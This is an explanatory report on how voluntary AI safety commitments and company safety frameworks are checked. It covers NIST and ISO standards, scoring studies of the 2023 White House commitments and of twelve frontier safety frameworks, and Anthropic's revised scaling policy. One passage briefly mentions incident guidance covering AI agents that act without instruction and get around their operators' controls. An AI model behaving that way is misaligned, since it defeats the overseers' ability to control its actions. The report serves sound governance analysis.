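# How voluntary AI safety commitments are evaluated against published standards and capability baselines

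## What can be checked: promises, standards and baselines

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that AI companies make about their systems without being legally required to. Most concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A company typically promises to test such a model before release, protect it from theft, and limit its use if it turns out to have a dangerous ability. Twenty leading AI companies have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. Many companies publish a safety framework, their own plan for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Some also advertise their systems as safer or more capable than the alternatives.

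People who ask whether AI companies keep their word often conflate three questions: whether the company kept its promise, whether the promise was good enough, and whether the product is better or safer than something else. Each question has to be checked against something different, so a yes to one doesn't answer the others.

### One promise, three yardsticks

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, promises: "Before we release a new model, outside experts will test whether it helps people carry out cyberattacks, and we will publish what they find."

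Whether Larkfield kept the promise depends on the promise's own text. An assessor needs the release date, the test date, the testers' names and the published findings, but not much knowledge of cyberattacks. If two consultants spent an afternoon with the model the day before release, and Larkfield published a paragraph about it online, then Larkfield kept its promise as worded. The wording can still be disputed, because consultants whom Larkfield pays may not count as "outside" experts, and an update to an old model may not count as a "new" one. An assessor who has to settle such points afterwards is partly writing the standard.

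An assessor can't use the promise's own text to decide whether the promise was adequate, and so needs a standard written by someone other than Larkfield, covering how long such a test should last, how skilled the testers should be, whether they should work with the model's safeguards switched off, and what result should delay a release. The last of these is a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework or rule requires stronger safeguards. Larkfield's promise doesn't include one, so the company could publish an alarming finding and release the model the next day without breaking the promise.

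Suppose Larkfield now advertises the model as the safest on the market. Checking this claim about the product requires a capability baseline, a measured reference level to compare the model's result with. The baseline could be Larkfield's previous model, a rival's model or human performance. The choice matters because the new model may be more dangerous than last year's but less dangerous than the rival's. For dangerous abilities, the comparison is often with people who have no AI system at all. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the system than a comparison group does without it. Both sides have to take the same test under the same conditions, or the difference between their results means little.

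A company can easily break a promise and still have a safe product. If the experts started work a week after release, Larkfield broke its promise, even if the model was harmless, while a company that promised nothing may have the safest product.

### What makes a yardstick usable

A criterion is usable for assessing a company if it is public before the assessment begins, two assessors working separately would reach the same answer with it, they can see the evidence, and the company cannot change the criterion on its own. An independent audit, in which an outside party examines a company against stated criteria and reports the result, needs criteria that meet all four conditions.

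Publishing a criterion early stops anyone from choosing it after seeing the result. The test questions, however, may need to stay secret for the test to be fair, because a model trained on them can score well from memory. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes one attempt to keep questions secret, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The programme, which NIST launched in July 2026, withholds its test data from models before testing and starts with systems that process images as well as text.

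Assessors can disagree about what a result means even when it is a number. They usually measure capability with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes how NIST's publication AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Its benchmark accuracy is 80 per cent, and any assessor who repeats the count will agree. But a buyer or a regulator usually wants to know how well the model would answer other, similar questions. If the 100 questions were a random draw from that wider population, chance alone leaves a margin of about eight points either way, so a rival that scores 84 may not be better. NIST proposes using generalised linear mixed models,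 a family of statistical models that can estimate this uncertainty more precisely if they are correctly specified. It tried them on data from 22 frontier language models and three common benchmarks.

Sound statistics cannot make up for a test that does not suit the question. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, reports that NIST's draft guidance describes automated benchmarks as best for structured, verifiable tasks that stay stable over time, and weaker where judgement is subjective, conditions change or a human takes part. They are therefore less suited to testing whether a model helps a beginner mount an attack. Evaluators must also interpret the scores, but a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover interpretation, adversarial testing of safeguards or tests of AI agents. Two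 laboratories could follow the document faithfully, get the same score and still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

Outsiders often see much less of the evidence than the company does. CSIS notes that even where a law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, they may publish a redacted or summarised version to protect commercial secrets. There are reasonable grounds for withholding material, especially when it describes how to misuse a model, but outsiders then have to trust the company about what they cannot read.

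A company's own safety framework fails the last test almost by definition, because the company wrote it and can rewrite it. It is worth it for outsiders to keep a dated copy and hold the company to that version, but they cannot stop the company from weakening a requirement it is about to miss.

### Standards for a process and standards for a product

A standard for a product's behaviour sets requirements that the product itself must meet. A crash helmet standard, for example, specifies a drop and the maximum force that may reach the head, and a helmet passes or fails. The equivalent for an AI model would name a test and a result that the model must reach or stay under. A standard for a management process sets requirements for the organisation, which must assign clear responsibilities, have a procedure for assessing risks, keep records and hold regular reviews. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework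 and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 are both process standards.

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for voluntary use by organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. The framework centres on four functions, set out in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). "Govern" covers policies, roles and the culture of the organisation. "Map" covers the system's purpose, its setting and the people it may affect. "Measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the results.

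Under "measure", NIST asks organisations to test a system before deployment and regularly afterwards, report the uncertainty of their measurements, document their test sets and tools, and bring in independent assessors or at least internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. Larkfield's afternoon with two consultants would fall well short of this. But NIST also wrote that the framework's actions are not a checklist, and that an organisation may select the categories it wants to apply. One item resembles a product requirement, in that the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed "the risk tolerance". However, the organisation determines and documents that tolerance itself under an earlier item. Two companies with identical models and test results could therefore make opposite decisions about release while both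 following the framework.

Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, also in 2023. ISO describes it as the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation directs its AI work. The Bureau of Indian Standards has published the full text as an identical Indian standard, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The clauses cover leadership, AI policy, risk assessment and treatment, the impact of AI systems, internal audit, management review and the correction of failures. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products with AI in them, from an insurer with a chatbot to a frontier developer. Each organisation sets its own objectives, as in NIST's framework.

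A company can obtain a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 from an outside body such as DQS. The catalogue entry for the European edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), names BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV as other certifiers. The certificate is evidence that a management system exists and meets the clauses, but it is poor evidence about any given model. Larkfield might rate the risk of cyberattacks as high, accept it under its own policy, have senior managers review the decision and still keep its certificate. The certificate may not even cover the people who trained the model, because the standard's definition of "organisation" includes only the part of a larger entity within the management system's scope. A company can also release a new model between audits.

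Process standards are still useful. A test result describes only one model, but a developer can carry its testing practices over to the next. A management system also produces records for outside assessors to examine. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations urged the US Commerce Department to preserve the core structure of NIST's framework during a planned revision. They praised the framework as a common language that is flexible enough to work across jurisdictions. These are sound reasons to use it for managing risk, but its flexibility makes it less suitable for evaluating compliance, because the more a framework can be adapted to each user, the less likely two assessors are to agree on whether the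 user has met it.

A process standard can be made more specific without becoming a product standard. A partnership under the US Treasury did this for finance in February 2026. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes the resulting 230 controls, which are organised under NIST's four functions and come with examples of "effective evidence". Under one control, the organisation examines the privacy risks of its AI systems and documents the results. Assessors can ask for that document and would agree on whether it exists. The organisation still decides how much privacy risk is too much, and adoption of the whole framework is voluntary.

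### Technical standards for frontier models in late 2026

NIST has done much of the American drafting through a centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI, and since autumn 2026 has been CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Under an executive order, federal agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

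The oldest of the centre's drafts, AI 800-1, covers the misuse of powerful models. More than 70 experts commented on the first version, and NIST added an appendix on model evaluation methods to the second. The work then seems to have stalled. At the end of 2025, Digital Policy Alert's tracker *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* showed no step after the consultation closed in March 2025. The newest draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how to measure uplift. The table also includes the two process standards and the NAAIMES document. None of the texts in the table binds a developer on its own.

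| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Risk management in any organisation | Final, 2023; revision in progress |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | Final, 2023 |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of foundation models | Second public draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark evaluations | Initial public draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics of benchmark scores | Final, February 2026 |
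| NAAIMES best practices | Conduct of evaluations | Final, July 2026 |
| SP 800-239 | Security of AI data centres | Initial public draft; comments to 25 September 2026 |
| Ten practices from NIST and two security agencies | Incidents during training and evaluation | Final, autumn 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Evaluation of uplift | Initial public draft, 24 November 2026; comments to 22 February |

The finished documents describe how to organise, measure or respond, but none contains a pass mark for a frontier model, perhaps because evaluation methods are still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the AI 800-2 draft, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". A pass mark would mean little if two laboratories ran the same test differently. Guidance on incidents is at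 a similarly early stage. The ten practices cover agents that act without instruction and get around their operators' controls, but NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the agency's main incident-response guide as future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is also considering a separate part for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

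Legislation does bind developers, or will once every act is in force. CSIS compared state bills in the US with the EU's rules and found that all of them require developers to have a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. They differ on outside evaluation, which California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave optional and Illinois S.B. 315 requires. The EU's regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws. It includes a Code of Practice, which harmonised European standards may later replace.

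These laws are binding in that a company can be penalized for failing to meet them, but their technical content still comes largely from the company. The American bills use specific figures, such as 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, to define which catastrophes count, but they do not set limits on a model's test scores. CSIS observes that the modest bills, which mirror existing industry practice, became law, while the most demanding ones failed. A legislature can therefore make a company's promise legally binding without settling whether the promise was adequate.

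Voluntary documents can also become binding through contracts. US procurement rules already require federal contractors to implement an older NIST catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft on data centres, once final, could enter procurement and commercial contracts in the same way.

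## The 2023 White House commitments, scored against their own text

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight more that signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

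The table summarises the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The last column gives the number of points each commitment was worth when researchers later scored the companies.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Attack their own models, with help from outside experts, to find dangerous abilities and other harms | 3 |
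| 2. Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 |
| 3. Model weight security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | 3 |
| 4. Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 |
| 5. Watermarking and provenance | Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish major new models' abilities, limits, proper uses and test results | 7 |
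| 7. Research on societal risks | Work on bias, privacy, child protection and AI safety | 4 |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about AI | 3 |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's permission.

The July signatories' promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else then on the market. In September the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own most powerful model. Without the change, a company that had never led the industry would have promised almost nothing about its models. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but the White House did not specify whether a state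 law would count.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the announcement, noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a later article, quoted defenders who considered the voluntary approach faster and more flexible than legislation, but found that the US still had no binding rules to ensure follow-through.

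The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), in which four academics scored all 16 signatories against the text of the eight commitments. The figures below come from the preprint, first posted in August 2025, which gives an average score of 52.3 per cent. The preprint's abstract gives 53 per cent, and the conference version gives 52.

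### From wording to a score

The White House set no test for when a company had done enough. Wang and colleagues therefore turned 30 excerpts from the commitments into yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, and scored 16 companies on all 30. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and policies, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

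One of the three indicators on weight security is based on the promise of "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues awarded the point only for evidence of access controls specific to the weights. OpenAI got the point because it had described an internal service that manages access to sensitive resources, including weights. Cohere had written that only authorised employees who needed cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools for their role could use them, but it got a zero because cloud infrastructure is not the same as weights. Inflection got a zero because it had restricted access to data and code, and Meta got a zero because it had stated an intention without evidence of acting on it.

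This is one of the clearest commitments, but scoring it still took some judgement. Google got the point for limiting access to necessary personnel for business purposes, though the printed justification does not mention weights. It is hard to see why that is better evidence than Cohere's.

Two authors scored all 480 pairs separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 per cent. They call this substantial agreement. However, two people who each award a point about half the time will agree on about half the pairs by chance, so the result is roughly midway between chance and full agreement. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion and refined the criteria along the way, after seeing where the scorers disagreed. The promises had been public since 2023, but the companies could not have read the detailed standard that decided their scores.

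The indicators are stricter than the promise in at least one place. Under the fourth commitment, a company could either set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, or include its AI systems in an existing bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Wang and colleagues scored these alternatives as two separate indicators. Google got one point out of two for extending its existing programme to generative AI, and Adobe, Amazon and Meta also got one. Inflection got one point for setting up a new programme but missed the other because it had no existing programme to extend. If either option had been enough for full marks, all five companies would have received them, and the average for this commitment would have been 50 per cent instead of 34.4.

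### The results

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 per cent), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3 per cent). The paper's text describes Anthropic and Microsoft as tied with OpenAI, but this looks like a slip. Its score tables add up to 24 points for Anthropic and 22 for Microsoft, and those totals fit the reported group averages. The scores describe the end of 2024, when OpenAI's flagship was o1 and Anthropic's was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they don't show how the companies rank today.

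The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0 per cent and the September signatories 42.5 per cent. The first group's two extra months probably explain little of the gap, since both groups had at least 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Inflection's result supports this explanation, since the company signed in July but scored 36.7 per cent, which would have been unremarkable in the September group.

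The other six July signatories were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and they took the top six places. They averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 39.0 per cent for the other companies. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because forum membership counted as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators. Those indicators are worth two of the 30 available points, so they explain at most 6.7 percentage points of a gap of about 35.

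Model weight security had the lowest average of any commitment, at 16.7 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, IBM and Nvidia, and no company got all three points. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats.

One of the eleven zeros, Palantir's, is doubtful. The paper's table for Palantir shows all three security points, awarded by default because Palantir is not a frontier model developer as far as the authors know, but the headline figures count it as a zero. With the three points, the average would be 22.9 per cent and the number of zeros ten. The overall finding holds either way, but neither score is very informative about Palantir, because the promise hardly applied to it.

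The same problem inflated the scores for watermarking. Eight companies whose flagship models produce no audio or images received all four points by default, which helped make this the highest-scoring commitment, at 92.2 per cent. Scale AI earned four of its 11 points this way. Excluding those four indicators would have lowered its score from 36.7 per cent to 26.9. Scale AI red-teams models for other developers, but it scored zero for internal red-teaming because it had not described red-teaming its own.

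### What a zero means

A zero means Wang and colleagues found no public document showing that the company had done what the indicator required, though it may have done so privately. Anthropic, for example, got a zero for limiting access to its weights because it had described its access management tools without saying that they restricted access to weights.

Companies can also have good reasons to say little about security, since a detailed account of their defences might help a thief. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much danger.

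Public reporting is different because the companies promised to publish the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Amazon, Google and Meta described such testing but not its results, and scored zero. If their models were within the scope of the commitments, those zeros come close to showing that the companies broke that promise.

A point does not prove that a company kept its commitment, because the authors relied on the company's own account and did not verify it independently. They also gave credit for a constructive step even when other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, received the child-protection point for its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the authors note that end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

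The scores also don't show that the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway. The automated search covered everything since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn points for things it had done months before signing. Measuring the effect of the commitments would require scores from before July 2023 as a baseline, and preferably scores for similar companies that never signed.

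Yes-or-no scoring also hides how much a company did. Salesforce scored zero for internal red-teaming despite running 19 exercises, because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. It also scored zero for external red-teaming despite running two exercises, because it had published too little about how it organised them. Cohere got the external red-teaming point for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. From the scores alone, a reader would conclude that Cohere had done more red-teaming than Salesforce, which may well be false.

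The total also depends on how many indicators each commitment yielded. Public reporting is worth seven points and weight security three. Offering a course in AI skills earns as much as having a programme to detect employees stealing a model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no indicators can leave out valuable information. They published the evidence behind every score so that others could apply different criteria, which makes the 480 individual justifications more useful than the ranking.

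### Would better promises have helped?

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments. They want commitments to be precise, with a specific goal and a description of the evidence that would show a company had met it. The seventh commitment was imprecise, because companies promised "protecting children", which could mean blocking abusive images or keeping young children away from chatbots. Wang and colleagues had to interpret the phrase, and chose to score work against child sexual abuse material. Another team could have chosen differently and produced different scores from the same documents.

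More precise wording would have helped less with weight security. The promise to let only people whose job requires it access model weights is already one of the more precise in the document, but most companies scored zero on it because the scorers lacked evidence. Only the second half of the paper's recommendation, on what counts as evidence, would have helped.

The paper also recommends tailoring commitments to each company or to its place in the AI supply chain. The White House did some of this in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which give Meta and Microsoft different obligations. Tailored commitments would have removed most of the default points for watermarking and the confusion over Palantir. Someone would still have to decide where each company belongs in the supply chain, and some belong in several places. Microsoft, for example, develops its own Phi models and also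 sells access to OpenAI's. The paper scored Microsoft on Phi-4, so a commitment that covered only model developers would have left out much of what Microsoft's customers use. Writing separate commitments for such a company, which the paper also suggests, would handle this better than sorting companies into groups.

The last recommendation in the study is that commitments should enable public verification, for example through a report six months after signing on what the company did about each promise. The study's biggest difficulty was that many zero scores were ambiguous. Far fewer would have been if every company had promised such a report, because failing to publish one would itself have been a breach. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches its commitments to its actions, which the study praises as a model for other companies.

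However, a company's report on itself is only a claim. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by releasing material about its models to the public, and Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues were able to reject both claims because the disagreement was about what the commitments meant. Checking a claim about who has access to a model's weights would instead require someone who can inspect the company's systems and keep the details confidential. The White House accord of September 2026 gives that role to outside auditors.

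## Company safety frameworks, scored against risk management in other industries

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, required them to decide in advance when a model would be too dangerous to release. The White House commitments had not required this. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, define thresholds at which a risk would become "intolerable", and not develop or deploy models beyond them. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more had joined by February 2025.

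Some observers doubted from the start that the companies would follow through. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) noted that four developers had agreed at the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park, to open their systems to testing before release. Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

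The companies also set their own thresholds. In Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared ones, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the promise to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found 12 companies that had published one and named six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. They then assessed the quality of the 12 frameworks.

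### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The study comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. By its criteria, a complete framework would have four parts. Risk identification lists the company's risks, how it will look for new ones, and the steps by which each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation sets out how much risk the company will accept and how it will notice that a model is nearing that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards, such as protection of the model's weights, filters against misuse, and evidence that a model will not act against its operators' wishes. Governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

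The 65 criteria come from a proposal that Campos and colleagues published earlier in 2025, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Three people who worked on the proposal also worked on the study, so SaferAI largely wrote the criteria it used, although it published the proposal before the results.

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, giving 780 scores in all. A company that does not mention a practice gets 0, one that partly addresses it gets 25, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three parts, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. Because the reviewers started from existing scores, readers cannot tell how often two people working separately would have agreed. Wang and colleagues did measure this for the White House commitments.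 SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so anyone can dispute them.

Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8. OpenAI, at 33 per cent, was the only other company above 25.

| Part of the framework | Highest score | Median | Best practice of all peers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
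| Risk treatment | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on committing to look for unknown kinds of risk before release, and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors in AI governance. All 12 scored zero on promising that outside evaluators could write up their findings without interference, although making that promise would take little effort and no new science.

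### How an imaginary company gets 54 per cent

The last column of the table shows what Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling. To calculate it, they took the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combined those scores using the study's weights. The invented example below does the same with three companies and three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Larkfield | Morrow | Tansley | Highest |
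|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists its risks | 50% | 50 | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| Specifies safeguards | 30% | 10 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Has outside audits | 20% | 0 | 25 | 90 | 90 |
| Weighted total | | 28 | 32.5 | 30.5 | 58 |

The ceiling of 58 is the sum of 50 per cent of 50, 30 per cent of 50 and 20 per cent of 90. No company comes near it because each is strong in a different area.

Taking the highest of the 12 companies' scores on each criterion gives a ceiling of 54 per cent. This is three times the median, which suggests that many low scores come from companies' choices rather than from the difficulty of the subject. If one company can promise annual outside audits, it is hard for another to argue that nobody could. However, the ceiling shows only that companies have put such promises in writing. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score comes from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google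 DeepMind, xAI and Meta, which the study classes as the frontier developers. A company whose models are far from any dangerous threshold can promise a great deal while giving up little. Because the ceiling uses the highest score each time, it is also likely to include any scores that were too generous.

G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, is one of those that raise the ceiling. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. This conflict of interest matters more for G42's third place than for the ceiling, which would fall by only about 1.5 percentage points without G42, based on the study's published scores and weights.

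### From vague wording to a testable pair

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept. It is most useful when it gives both a probability and a severity, as in Stelling and colleagues' example of a chance below 1 per cent per year of more than $500 million in damage. A company cannot measure this risk directly before it releases a model, so it needs measurable substitutes. A key risk indicator is a sign of how high the risk is, usually the model's result on a test of some dangerous ability. A key control indicator is a sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. A framework should link the two by stating what level the control indicator must reach once the risk indicator reaches a given level.

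Suppose Larkfield writes in its framework, "If a model gives meaningful uplift to cyberattackers, we will apply appropriate safeguards." Two assessors could disagree about what uplift is meaningful and which safeguards are appropriate. The table shows one way to fix this, using invented numbers.

| Element | Vague wording | Testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | We will not accept severe harm | Less than a 1% chance per year that our models contribute to a cyberattack costing over $500 million |
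| If (risk indicator) | The model gives meaningful uplift | With its safeguards off, the model breaks into at least 3 of 10 simulated company networks it has never seen |
| Then (control indicator) | We will apply appropriate safeguards | With the safeguards on, an outside team making 1,000 attempts gets usable help with an attack fewer than 10 times |
| Otherwise | We may consider a pause | We will not release the model until it passes |

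Assessors could now agree on whether Larkfield had met its requirement, but not on whether the requirement was strict enough. It allows fewer than 10 successes in 1,000 attempts, or less than 1 per cent. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. To show that this limit keeps the risk below its tolerance, Larkfield would have to estimate how many attackers will try, how soon it will block them, and how much damage the successful ones could do.

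None of the 12 companies had written anything this complete. xAI specified a severity (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks) but no probability. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50 per cent, for explaining why it paired its thresholds with its safeguards.

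Vague wording can also score well. G42 got 90 per cent for describing how secure its models should be at each level of capability, although one of its requirements was that theft of the weights should be "highly unlikely". It got zero on the matching criterion for numerical targets, which is a better guide to what an assessor could test.

### Revisions and rivals

Two companies rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. One of them, xAI, published a draft in February 2025 that included specific capability thresholds and a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted both those thresholds and the testing commitment, and changed many instances of "would" to "may".

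Google DeepMind had defined one of its thresholds as substantially accelerating AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In the next version of its framework, it replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", which is harder to test. It also stopped naming the three internal councils involved in its decisions. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the company was correcting its framework or weakening its commitments. The changes may still have had good reasons, and a company can strengthen its practice while simplifying its documents.

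Other promises weaken without any revision because they depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model may not count if a rival's model can already do the same. Google DeepMind's newer framework lets the company consider a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar clauses.

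The reasoning behind such clauses has some merit. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, Larkfield prevents little harm by withholding its own. The Frontier Model Forum has also argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But if every company reasons this way, the total risk can become large while each truthfully says that it added only a little. Larkfield can relax its safeguards because Morrow has, and Tansley can then point to both of them.

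### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023 and described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, researchers at the research organisation GovAI, explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this commitment always had an exception. At first, the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor on course to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Many people nonetheless took the commitment to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

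Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, now lists the company's own plans in one column of a table and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do, but security strong enough to resist the most capable state hackers now appears only as a recommendation.

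An appendix sets out when Anthropic would do more. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will match their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor finds a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

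Anthropic's working definition of "highly capable" is demanding, since it requires a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in the post announcing it. Its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the safeguards it expected to need were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had judged RAND's own highest level of security for model weights "currently not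 possible".

The main argument, however, is that if Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise, although Anthropic had always been able to revise it.

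Williams and Freund accept that the competition problem is real, but they object to much of Anthropic's response. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report that admits to a high risk and then justifies release will get much less attention. Other companies may also copy the weaker promises without adding anything in return. If Anthropic believes that only regulation can solve the problem, they say, it should campaign harder for it. They also suggest promises Anthropic could have made regardless of its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They still ended up more favourable than they began, because they prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep.

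Honesty does not make the new promises easier to check, although it is a fair defence of the revision. Under the old policy, Anthropic needed a reason to relax strong safeguards, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and needs evidence about its rivals before it has to strengthen them. Much of that evidence concerns other companies' unreleased models, and Anthropic acknowledges it will often have to rely on its own judgement. If Anthropic does not delay, outsiders cannot tell whether it broke its promise or decided that the condition did not apply.

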